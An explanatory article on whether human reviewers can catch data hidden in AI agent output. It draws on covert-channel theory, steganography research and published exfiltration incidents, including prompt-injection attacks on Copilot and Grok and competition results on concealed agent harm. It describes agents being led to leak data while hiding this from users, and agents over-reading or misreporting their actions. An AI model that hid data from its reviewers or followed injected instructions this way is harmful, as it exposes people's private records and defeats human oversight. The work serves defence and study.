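# Can human reviewers detect data hidden in ordinary-looking AI agent output?

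## What counts as data hidden in agent output, and what is a reviewer asked to do?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to send mail, write files, run code and call web services, often with access to an organisation's private records. Everything it sends outside the organisation, including emails and web requests, is its outbound traffic. In content review, a person or program reads that traffic and decides whether it may leave. The purpose is to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone with no right to it.

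Suppose an insurer's agent, which can read customer records, drafts a thirty-page report on the year's claims for an outside reinsurer. A manager reads and approves the draft, and the report goes out by email. Vendors recommend roughly this arrangement. Zoho, which sells business email software, recommends it for moderate-risk messages. For messages to new contacts, bulk mail and anything with legal exposure, it recommends that a senior reader review the draft or a person take over. Lecture slides from UT Austin give a stricter rule: an agent should always get someone's consent before taking outward and irreversible actions. The reasoning seems sound, because the recovery tools that restore deleted files can't undo a leak.

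NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, comes closest to an official description of the manager's job. It leaves every decision that can be automated to software filters, and adds human review where full automation is impossible or where an organisation wants a second check. The filters can look for specific words and for hidden content. A separate control on exfiltration covers both deliberate and accidental leaks, and its techniques include "monitoring for steganography" (the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking carrier). The human-review control does not specify a detection rate that reviewers must reach or a method for finding hidden content. An insurer that relies on the manager alone is therefore asking one person to do work that the catalogue divides among many tools.

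### Four cases

Customer data could get out of the insurer in four quite different ways, and a good reader's chances are different in each.

The simplest kind is sensitive data in plain view, such as a table in an appendix with names, diagnoses and policy numbers. Reading is enough to catch this if the reader knows what the report is allowed to contain, but that can be hard to judge. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) presents 1,000 test scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical scenario gave the agent 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. An agent that books appointments, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Two specialists in each area independently decided what each task required, and they agreed well but not completely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.75 and 0.82 (0 is chance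 agreement and 1 is perfect). A manager without a list of what the task requires has to make the same judgement page by page.

Sensitive facts can also leave by paraphrase or implication. The report might mention that the only claimant over ninety in a certain village has started dialysis. It gives no name or policy number, but many people in the village could supply both. Data loss prevention software scans outbound material for known secrets and for patterns such as card numbers, so it has little to match here. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 pieces of agent traffic. A search for canaries (planted fake secrets whose appearance proves a leak) found 8% of the leaks, and adding pattern matching raised that to 18%. A language model that judged meaning found 92.6%, but it also flagged 6.2% of the innocent pieces. People who know the subject can also differ over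 paraphrase. A specialist who rechecked 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94, and the other six involved reworded medical terms that were ambiguous.

With a hidden payload, the report is a dull, accurate account of the year's claims, and no sentence in it reveals anything private, even to a reader who knows every customer. But someone who knows what to look for can recover customer data from features of the text that everybody else takes for ordinary variation. The payload is the hidden data, measured in bits, and it need not be large to do harm. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that an organisation's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, that takes less than nine minutes to leak. Closer reading helps with a paraphrase because anyone with the right background can recognise the private information from the meaning of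 the text. A hidden payload isn't part of that meaning, so a manager can understand every sentence and still miss it.

Finally, data can leave by a route the manager never sees, such as a web request the agent made while writing the report, even if the report itself is clean. *AgentLeak* lists seven pathways: the final output, messages between agents, the inputs an agent gives its tools, the results they return, shared memory, logs, and stored files. Someone who approves the final output sees only the first. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), another study of leaks from agents, has a similar list and says that leakage "should not be reduced to verbatim dumping alone".

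El Yagoubi and colleagues found a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's entire medical record to a second agent. In their main experiment, 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%) had a clean final output but exposed sensitive data in messages between agents or in shared memory. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, so current rates may differ. The benchmark also counts needless sharing between agents inside one system as a leak, even though that data has not yet reached an outsider. The 41.7% therefore measures how much a reader of the final output misses. It is a poor measure of how often data escapes, and published incidents are a better guide to that.

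### Covert channels and the prisoners' letters

This problem long predates AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Customers can complain when a program gives wrong results, but a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it.

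Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Some use storage, where the program leaves data for another program to collect. Some use legitimate channels, such as the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode information in it. The rest are covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

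In this scheme, the insurer's report belongs in the same category as the bill, because both are meant to be sent but could carry hidden information. Lampson thought that a strict format could cut the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, though removing it entirely would take more drastic measures. The paper's remedy is to let the customer determine what goes into the channel. This works for a bill because the customer can calculate it from published prices, but nobody could do the same for thirty pages of prose without writing the report themselves.

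Usage has shifted since then. Millen explains that a covert channel connects two parties who are not allowed to communicate at all, while information hiding is for parties who are allowed to communicate but whose words a censor reads. The manager is in the censor's position. But engineers also began to use "covert channel" for channels inside permitted network traffic, and in this wider sense the term covers any route that carries information in a way its overseers do not see.

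The standard picture of the censor's position is the Prisoners' Problem, which the cryptographer G. J. Simmons formulated in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters through the warden, who reads them all and allows the exchange only while the contents seem open and harmless. The prisoners must therefore hide their plan in letters that he will let through. With an AI agent, the outbound report is the letter and the reviewer is the warden.

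According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons's prisoner story was something of a ruse to get academics to work on a problem that was still classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider how the other's equipment might smuggle forbidden data past its monitors. The sensor is arguably more like an AI agent than the prisoner is, because it is a machine whose reports have a proper purpose but whose inner workings the inspector cannot take on trust.

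The comparison makes the reviewer seem more alert than the insurer's manager is likely to be. Simmons's warden has every reason to suspect a plot and reads the letters with that in mind, while the manager has no particular reason to suspect anything and is probably just checking the figures.

Wardens can also be active, meaning they alter what they pass on. Anderson and Petitcolas describe twentieth-century postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" A manager who can only approve or reject is a passive warden.

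### What a hidden message needs

Encryption and steganography pose very different problems for a reviewer. Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it, but they can still see that something unreadable is there. A reviewer can therefore stop it without any skill in codebreaking, by following a rule that blocks unreadable material. A NIST control of this sort tells organisations to stop encrypted information from bypassing their checks by decrypting it, blocking it or ending the session. It counts any encoded data that the filters do not recognise as encrypted. Steganography hides the existence of the message, so a reviewer following such a rule would see nothing to block. The prisoners could also combine the two methods by encrypting a message before hiding it in their letters.

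Researchers call an ordinary text a cover text, and a text of the same kind with a message hidden inside it a stego text. Steganalysis is the task of telling them apart. In older methods the sender altered an existing text, so anyone who obtained the original could compare the two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since about 2019 towards text that a language model writes from scratch around the message, which leaves no original to compare. With either method, a manager reviewing an agent's report normally has only the one draft.

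Every hidden message needs a sender, a receiver and a convention they share. Yan and colleagues define a steganographic system as three procedures: one generates a secret key, one uses the key to embed the message, and one uses the same key to extract it. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the usual assumption is that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. The receiver can be anyone who will see the report, not just the person it is addressed to. If the report ends up on a public website, the receiver could be any member of the public.

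*AgentLeak* grades its scenarios by how the agent comes to leak, and half of them involve no attacker. In those, the agent leaks through carelessness, either because somebody configured it badly or because the model was overly helpful and included more than the task required. Careless leaks appear in plain view, in paraphrase or on an unseen route. Hidden payloads need a convention, so they don't occur in careless leaks, where nobody at the other end knows there is anything to extract.

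An outsider can also trick an agent, usually through prompt injection, which the slides from UT Austin define as untrusted input that redirects a model away from what its user wanted. The outsider controls nothing inside the insurer, so the instructions have to arrive in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. A record of the agent's inputs may therefore contain evidence that is missing from the finished report.

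The worst case is tampering, where someone has altered the model or the serving system, the software that runs the model and passes on its text. The most serious grade in *AgentLeak* covers compromised tools, malicious software components and insiders with valid credentials, but it leaves out attacks on a model's training. In a tampered system, the convention can be in place before the manager commissions the report, and the agent's inputs need not contain any trace of it. A hidden payload is most plausible in this case. The manager usually can't tell from the draft which kind of agent wrote it, and a customer's name in the wrong table looks the same whether it got there accidentally or deliberately.

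### Counting hits and misses

Studies of human and automated reviewers report results using a few standard measures. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 reports, 100 of which leak something.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that leak | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent reports | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All reports | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of offending items that the reviewer catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent items that the reviewer flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are offending, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

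Experiments most readily report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, but it can be very misleading. This reviewer is right 890 times in 1,000, or 89%. Someone who approved every report without reading it would be right 900 times and catch no hidden data. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy suits samples with roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of item.

Many experiments do use a balanced sample, half cover texts and half stego texts. On such a test:

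accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

The reviewer in the table would score 85%. The AI judge in *AgentLeak*, with a recall of 92.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, would score about 93%. The formula gives 50% whenever recall and the false-alarm rate are equal. Both rates are 100% for a person who flags everything, 0% for one who flags nothing, and about 50% for one who tosses a coin. Each of these people is as likely to flag an innocent text as an offending one, so their flags carry no information. A score of 50% on a half-and-half test therefore counts as guessing, whatever share of the leaks the reviewer caught.

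On a test of 100 texts, a reader who only guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so a score of 55% on a test this small is little evidence that the reader noticed anything.

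## How has data actually left AI agents in published incidents?

Recall and false-alarm rates measure only how well reviewers judge the material they see. In many of the leaks published in 2025 and 2026, the data was outside the ordinary-looking answer shown to the user, usually in a web request that the agent or its software sent. Most of those cases were demonstrations by security researchers. The confirmed real losses were mainly accidents in which the data was usually in plain view, in places that apparently nobody had checked.

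### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and it became public in June 2025. The attack began when an outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot used that email to answer a question, it also collected other company data and included a reference to an outside image in its answer. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), Outlook or Teams then fetched the image automatically, sending the data out with the request. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen, at most, an image.

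Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known use against customers. The same paper covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. In this attack, the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own machines might hold no record of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

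Varonis, another security firm, disclosed three Copilot flaws in 2026, each of which needed one click on a link that looked legitimate. The January flaw exposed the user's name, location and details from past chats. That attack kept running after the user closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The June flaw, in Copilot's business version, exposed emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web.

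The August flaw is the one that could expose passwords as well as email. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* describes a demonstration in which Copilot searched a mailbox and sent what it found to an outside server in a web request. The attack converted the data before sending it, so a person shown the request would have seen a string of characters rather than a readable password. Varonis' *CoSnitch* says the attack could move large volumes of data without setting off the usual security alarms. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and the patches arrived on August 18, 2026.

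Accounts disagree about which product had the August flaw. Techzine and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) named Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the United Nations University (UNU) says the flaw affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version. An insurer using the business version would have had more reason to worry about the June flaw.

The other August case involved Grok, xAI's assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, whoever controlled the page could get the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and current chat history. Adversa AI, the security firm that found the flaw, reports in *Grok chat history leak* (2026) that the user didn't have to click anything else and got no warning. Adversa told xAI in June and could still reproduce the leak on August 19. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing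 Your Chat History* (2026) reports that the attack worked in about 40% of Adversa's roughly 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20% and 60%.

### Data that really left

Real leaks have often been much cruder than hiding data in ordinary-looking output. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The screenshots came from over 300 organisations, some showed billing records, and anyone who opened one could see what it was.

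In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported an accidental leak involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's "Don't Ask Again" feature relies on a settings file on the developer's machine, and passwords and keys could end up in that file. If the developer then published the project with the file inside, those secrets became public. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 elsewhere, including in old versions of projects and saved transcripts of chats with agents. The secrets were readable, but a developer checking the code would have had little reason to open a settings file.

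Another coding assistant exposed live passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that the exposure began during a routine code review, when the assistant could not find a configuration file and read far more of the computer's settings than it needed. It read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. The assistant acknowledged the leak in its output. That admission is a useful lead, but a language model can misreport its earlier actions, so a log of what the assistant read and sent would be better evidence.

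Sometimes the vendor's software sends the data. In July 2026 a security researcher captured the network traffic of Grok's coding tool and found it uploading users' entire code repositories in the background. According to *Grok 4.5发布后遭安全质疑* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the uploads included deleted material from a project's history and happened even when the user had told the tool not to read local files.

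Huxiu's *Grok CLI被曝偷偷上传用户代码仓库和API密钥至xAI服务器* (2026) reports that a blogger then tested Grok CLI on a made-up repository. The blogger asked for a one-word reply, and the tool uploaded the whole repository to xAI's storage, along with a settings file from a different company's agent that contained a working access key. Uploads had been on by default before the exposure, but xAI had since switched them off remotely, so the blogger had to turn them back on for the test. xAI responded that it kept no data from business customers who had chosen zero retention and that other users could turn retention off. Elon Musk promised to delete the data already collected. This differs from theft by a stranger because the data went to the tool's own maker, but a user reading the one-word reply would not have known that the repository had been uploaded.

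Criminals have also used agents to find data to steal. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, describes malware that looked for AI coding tools on a victim's computer and used them to search for files likely to contain passwords and keys. The victim hadn't asked the agent for anything, so there was no answer to review.

### A competition with concealment in the rules

Individual incidents don't show how often attacks succeed, because failed attacks rarely make the news. A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan measured this for concealed attacks. Its partners included the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several leading AI companies. Participants used prompt injection through emails, web pages and code. An attempt counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer concealed this from the user.

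*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

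Even at 0.5%, the lowest of these rates, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 tries. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of running out of ideas. The 0.5% rate applies only to attacks, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. Dziemian therefore somewhat overstates the danger in arguing that the rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Gray Swan also sells protection against such attacks.

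The 3.2% is the share of all attempts that caused harm and left no sign in the answer, not the share of attacks that a reviewer would miss. If six of 100 attempts cause harm and three of those leave no sign, someone reading the answers could in principle catch half of the harmful attempts. If only three cause harm and all three leave no sign, the reader could catch none, but the competition would still record 3%. The harm was also not always a leak, since some scenarios involved shopping assistants and smart-home controls. The competition does show that, across many models and tasks, an outsider can often get an agent to do harm and give an answer that shows no sign of it in the same run.

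### Is the reader watching the wrong channel?

These cases seem to suggest that someone who reviews an agent's visible text is looking for leaks in the wrong place. The table compares the main incidents by whether the visible text was the right place to look.

| Case | What data left | Route | What a person would see | Found or reported by | Demonstration or real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Company data available to Copilot | Automatic web request | An answer, at most with an image | Aim Security | Demonstration |
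| Grok coding tool (July 2026) | Code repositories and an access key | Background upload | In one test, a one-word reply | Huxiu | Real uploads to the vendor |
| Copilot Personal (August 2026) | Mailbox contents, including passwords | Web request | Copilot opening after a click on a link | Varonis | Demonstration |
| Grok chat history (August 2026) | Name, rough location, subscription tier, chats | Web request | No warning | Adversa AI | Demonstration |
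| Screenshots on GitHub (September 2026) | Over 13,000 internal screenshots | Public posts | The screenshots themselves | Markovic | Real accident |
| Coding assistant (November 2026) | Live passwords and personnel-system tokens | Sessions that took in whole configuration files | The assistant's later admission | Udinmwen | Real exposure |
| Claude Code settings (November 2026) | 2,282 secrets | Public code repositories | The secrets, for anyone who opened the right file | Apiiro | Real accident |

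The conclusion is mostly right for the attacks and the Grok upload. The data travelled separately from the answer, so a person who read only the answer would have had little or nothing to object to. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) similarly found in the laboratory that checks on an agent's text output missed 95% of successful leaks that were visible in its network traffic.

The accidental leaks fit less well because the data wasn't hidden. A reader would have recognised an internal billing screenshot immediately, and could have found a password in a settings file by opening it. Reviewers could have caught these leaks by reading the right files before they became public. How reliably people spot sensitive material in plain view, even when looking for it, is a separate question with its own evidence.

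Published attacks are also a biased sample. Security researchers look for leaks that the victim doesn't notice, because those are the ones vendors treat as serious. A customer list that an agent pasted into an email in full view of the person approving it would hardly count as a discovery. Researchers are publishing many attacks on AI agents; Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four separate ones in about ten days of July 2026. Because of the bias, published demonstrations exaggerate how often leaks in general bypass the visible text, but they are good evidence that such leaks are possible in widely used products.

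Copilot's answer goes to an employee inside the company, while the web request goes outside. The insurer's manager, by contrast, reads a report that will be sent outside the company, so the report is one of the things worth checking. But an agent tricked by a claimant's document could send customer records out in a web request before the manager opens the draft.

Reviewers could also inspect the requests an agent sends. In the Copilot Personal demonstration, a reviewer might not have recognised a password in the request, but could have asked why an assistant was sending an unreadable string to an unfamiliar server. Agents can make far more requests than a person could read, so in practice this is a job for software that inspects network logs or looks for planted canaries.

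### Has an agent hidden data in its prose?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a deployed agent hiding stolen data in the wording of an email or report, though two episodes come close.

The earlier one is a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024. As *Trust No AI* (2024) describes it, a malicious email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and include a link in its answer. The link contained data from the inbox in a form the user couldn't see, and clicking it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. This time the hidden data was inside the text on the screen, but it was attached to a link rather than hidden in the sentences themselves.

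The other episode happened in ordinary use. Starting with version 2.1.91, released on April 2, 2026, Claude Code checked whether certain users appeared to be in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that it sent the result to Anthropic through barely perceptible changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with a user's request. This was steganography in text sent by a deployed agent. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the feature on July 1 and that an employee called it an "experiment".

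This case only partly resembles the insurer's problem. Anthropic's programmers wrote the code that made the marks, and the model had no part in it. The marks also conveyed only a few facts about the user's setup, far less than a file of customer records contains. Still, the feature ran for almost three months before it became widely known. The Decoder credits a Reddit user with finding it, while eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, credits a web developer who discovered it through the hidden code while researching the tool's privacy. The security company Malwarebytes now advises worried developers to capture the tool's full requests and examine them for unexpected marks.

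Developers could inspect Claude Code because it runs on their own computers, but customers usually can't inspect a model that runs on a provider's servers. If someone had tampered with such a model to make it hide data in its reports, there might be no readable code to find. Researchers exposed the Grok and Copilot leaks by attacking the products or capturing their traffic, but a captured report with a hidden payload would still look normal.

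This makes the lack of confirmed cases weak evidence. How reassuring it is depends on how likely a case is to become public. As an invented example, suppose ten organisations had lost data through hidden payloads and each loss had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred such losses it would fall below 1%, so hearing about none would be good evidence against losses on that scale. But if each loss had only a 0.1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the hundred would be about 90%.

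A better reason to think hidden payloads have been rare is that attackers haven't needed them. A single web request can carry a whole chat history, and the attacker only has to put instructions on a page the model will read. Hiding the same material in prose requires an agreed way of encoding it and probably a lot more text. This reason gets weaker as organisations block the easier routes. If an agent can't contact unfamiliar servers but can still send approved reports, those reports become an attacker's remaining way to get data out.

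## Can people tell text with a hidden message from ordinary text?

If approved reports become an attacker's only remaining way to get data out, security depends largely on whether the person approving them can tell that something is wrong. Few researchers have tested this directly. In the clearest recent test, people who were looking for hidden messages did no better than guessing. In an older experiment, some readers noticed bad wording in texts that carried messages, but nobody suggested that a message was there. Some people can recognise AI-written articles almost perfectly, but that skill may not help much with an agent's reports, because the innocent ones are AI-written too.

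### Readers who knew what to look for

In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) tested three readers on texts by three language models. For each model, they randomly mixed 250 texts without a hidden message and 250 with one, and the readers judged whether each text was machine-generated with hidden information inside. Yan and Murawaki hid the messages with their own method, which aims to keep every word exactly as likely as it would be in the model's normal output.

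The numbers of flagged texts in this table follow from the paper's percentages.

| Model that wrote the texts | Stego texts flagged (of 250) | Cover texts flagged (of 250) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 118 | 129 | 47.2% | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 103 | 120 | 41.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 131 | 128 | 52.4% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

With the first two models, the readers flagged more innocent texts than stego texts. This is probably just chance. The margin of error for someone guessing on 500 texts is:

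1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.044

Someone who is guessing will score between 45.6% and 54.4% about 19 times in 20, and all three results are in that range. Together, the readers were right 725 times in 1,500, or 48.3%, plus or minus about 2.5 points. If their true accuracy were 55%, a total this low would be very unlikely.

The percentages are consistent with 500 verdicts per model, but the paper doesn't explain how three people produced them. They may have divided the texts, or each read all of them and taken a majority vote. Either way, one reader who was good at spotting hidden messages would have raised the totals well above 50%, so probably none of the three was. But three people are far too few to show that nobody can spot them.

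The texts were also very short. The paper's main experiments hid a 128-bit message in each text. If the human test did the same, its texts were about 22 to 36 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). That is a sentence or two, whereas the insurer's manager has to approve thirty pages.

The hidden messages may also have left no signs for readers to find. The paper states that statistical classifiers already beat people at this task, but its own classifiers scored between 47.7% and 52.6% on texts made with this method, which is also no better than guessing. The experiment therefore tested people on about the hardest kind of stego text. It is good evidence that careful reading fails against such text, but it doesn't show how people would do against cruder methods.

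### Noticing that a text is odd

Cruder methods can leave signs that a reader will notice. Grosvald and Orgun (2012), in *Human- Versus Computer-Generated Text-Based Steganography*, compared two older approaches. In one, software replaced some words in an existing article, leaving an occasional word that didn't fit. An article on dinosaurs, for example, dated their extinction to "65 million things ago". In the other, a person wrote a new text to carry the hidden message, and the result read like ordinary prose.

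Their first experiment used 31 students, all native English speakers, who did not know its purpose. Each student read an ordinary text, a text with replaced words and a human-written text with a hidden message, in random order, and rated each for naturalness and clarity from 1 to 7. Naturalness averaged 5.55 for the ordinary texts, 4.58 for those with replaced words and 5.42 for the human-written texts with hidden messages. Clarity averaged 5.81, 4.90 and 5.29, respectively. On both measures, only the texts with replaced words scored significantly lower than the ordinary ones.

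Readers did not clearly notice a difference in naturalness between the human-written stego texts and ordinary prose, but the study does not show that the two were equally natural. The measured gap was only 0.13 points, with large uncertainty because there were only 31 readers. Calculations from the paper's test statistics suggest that the ordinary texts could have been anywhere from about 0.6 points less natural to 0.85 points more natural. The upper end is almost as large as the 0.97-point gap for replaced words.

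Reviewers couldn't reliably detect replaced words from the lower ratings either, because the students' ratings varied a lot. Suppose the ratings followed a bell curve and a reviewer flagged every text that scored below about 5.1, halfway between the two averages. The reviewer would catch roughly 63% of the texts with replaced words, but would also flag about 36% of the ordinary ones. That is better than guessing, but an insurer would probably soon abandon a check that held back a third of its ordinary reports.

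The second experiment used two busy internet forums, where readers had no reason to expect anything unusual. On each forum, the researchers invented two users, one who posted texts with replaced words and one who posted human-written stego texts. To attract attention, one user attacked the forum's point of view and the other defended it, and the researchers swapped these roles on the second forum. The hidden messages confirmed the time of a meeting and offered a prize to anyone who decoded them.

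Grosvald and Orgun then sorted the public replies by how much suspicion they expressed. Most replies discussed only what the post said. Many complained about the English in the posts with replaced words, with remarks like "Do you speak English?" Two people suspected that a computer was involved. One suggested a web translation service, and the other compared the posts to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the gaps in a story with random words. Nobody suggested that a post might contain a hidden message, and nobody commented on the language of the human-written posts.

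The Mad Libs comparison was very close to how the software had made the text, yet even this reader did not suggest that the words might carry a message. Inferring that a text conceals something is much harder to justify than noticing that it is odd. Poor translation, hurried editing and limited English are far more common than steganography, so a sensible reader will think of them first. None of the public replies mentioned a possible hidden message, though some forum users may have had suspicions that they didn't post.

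The insurer's manager is in much the same position as the forum users. If a sentence in the claims report contained a word that made no sense, the manager would probably correct it or blame the model. An organisation could make its reviewers more useful by asking them to report strange wording to a security team, without expecting them to work out the cause. This would help only against hiding methods that produce strange wording.

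People may be better than software at spotting stego text of this kind. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) argues that low-quality or irrational stego texts easily fooled the classifiers of the time, although a person could tell them apart from normal writing. It gives this as a reason to build better classifiers. Language models have improved a good deal since then, so software may now catch much of the nonsense that only people used to catch.

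Another visible flaw is an abrupt ending. According to the survey by Yan and colleagues, the text in current experiments usually stops as soon as the hidden message is complete, which looks obviously unnatural. In Yan and Murawaki's classifier tests, each ordinary text was exactly as long as the text with a hidden message it was paired with, so both could break off in the same way. If the human readers saw similar pairs, they couldn't use abrupt endings to tell the texts apart, as readers outside the laboratory might. Even so, a manager whose report stopped mid-sentence would probably suspect a software fault.

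### Good writing can still carry a message

Yan and colleagues surveyed 95 papers on generating stego text, which is text with a hidden message, and found that most had no human evaluation. Many researchers instead measure how far the stego text departs from a language model's normal output. Yan and colleagues warn that people may still notice something odd even when a method scores perfectly on this measure, because the model's normal output may itself look strange to a person.

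Researchers who recruit readers may ask them only about quality. In *TI-StegoAlign*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) had ten researchers with computing backgrounds rate 900 texts from six hiding methods. The readers scored each text from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and how well it kept the meaning of a reference text. The paper's own method came first on all three, with averages between 4.65 and 4.70. The lowest average for fluency was 3.55, where 3 meant noticeable problems and 5 meant fluent, human-like prose.

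This was a careful comparison of writing quality. All ten people rated every text without knowing which method had produced it, and their ratings agreed fairly well. But every text they rated contained a hidden message, and nobody asked them to look for one. Without ratings of ordinary texts, there is no way to tell whether 4.65 is better or worse than normal. Fluent text can also be detectable, since software classifiers told the winning method's highly rated texts from ordinary ones about 61% of the time on average.

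*OD-Stega* (2024) used GPT-4 in place of human readers, instructing it to act as a human evaluator and judge whether a person had probably written each of several hundred stego texts. GPT-4 was more likely to label a text suspicious when the method hid more data in it. Human readers might plausibly show the same pattern, since hiding more data with this method means departing further from the generating model's normal word choices, but GPT-4's verdicts are not evidence of what people notice. The test was also about human authorship, which reviewers would have no reason to ask about in a report they know an agent wrote.

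By far the largest trial of this general kind tested a watermark, a statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's text so that it can recognise the text later. Dathathri, See and colleagues (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024) tested Google's SynthID-Text watermark on live users of its Gemini chatbot. Google sent a random share of questions to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to the normal version, and the researchers compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

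Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for watermarked text than for normal text, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and normal answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

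A watermark shows only where a text came from, and Google designed this one so that a program with the right key could detect it, so it is not the kind of hidden message that concerns the insurer. To a user without the key, though, it is similar, because the choice of words contains a pattern the user cannot see. The trial is strong evidence that a very large amount of text can contain such a pattern without making people like the answers less.

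The user ratings are weaker evidence about detection, because users were judging whether an answer was good and had no reason to look for a pattern. Someone who noticed a slightly unusual phrase in a useful answer is unlikely to have clicked thumbs-down. Most users presumably don't rate most answers, so there were probably far fewer than 20 million human judgments.

Dathathri and colleagues did find in laboratory tests that the watermark made a model's answers to the same question less varied. A reader might in principle notice this by comparing many answers, but not from a single draft, which is all the manager has.

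### People who can recognise AI writing

Some readers are extremely good at the closely related task of recognizing AI-written text, so the results so far don't necessarily mean that people are bad at spotting statistical patterns in prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read nonfiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. In every batch of 60, half the articles came from American publications, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

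Four of the nine participants rarely or never used chatbots for writing. On the first batch, they did about as well as guessing, catching 56.7% of the AI-written articles but also flagging about 52% of the human-written ones. The other five, who regularly used chatbots for writing, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged only about 4%, for an accuracy of around 94%. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles. They had no training for the task and weren't told which answers they had got wrong.

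In their written explanations, the experts pointed to words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", as well as formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with the experts' 4.39. An insurer therefore has little reason to rely on a manager's confidence that a report looks fine.

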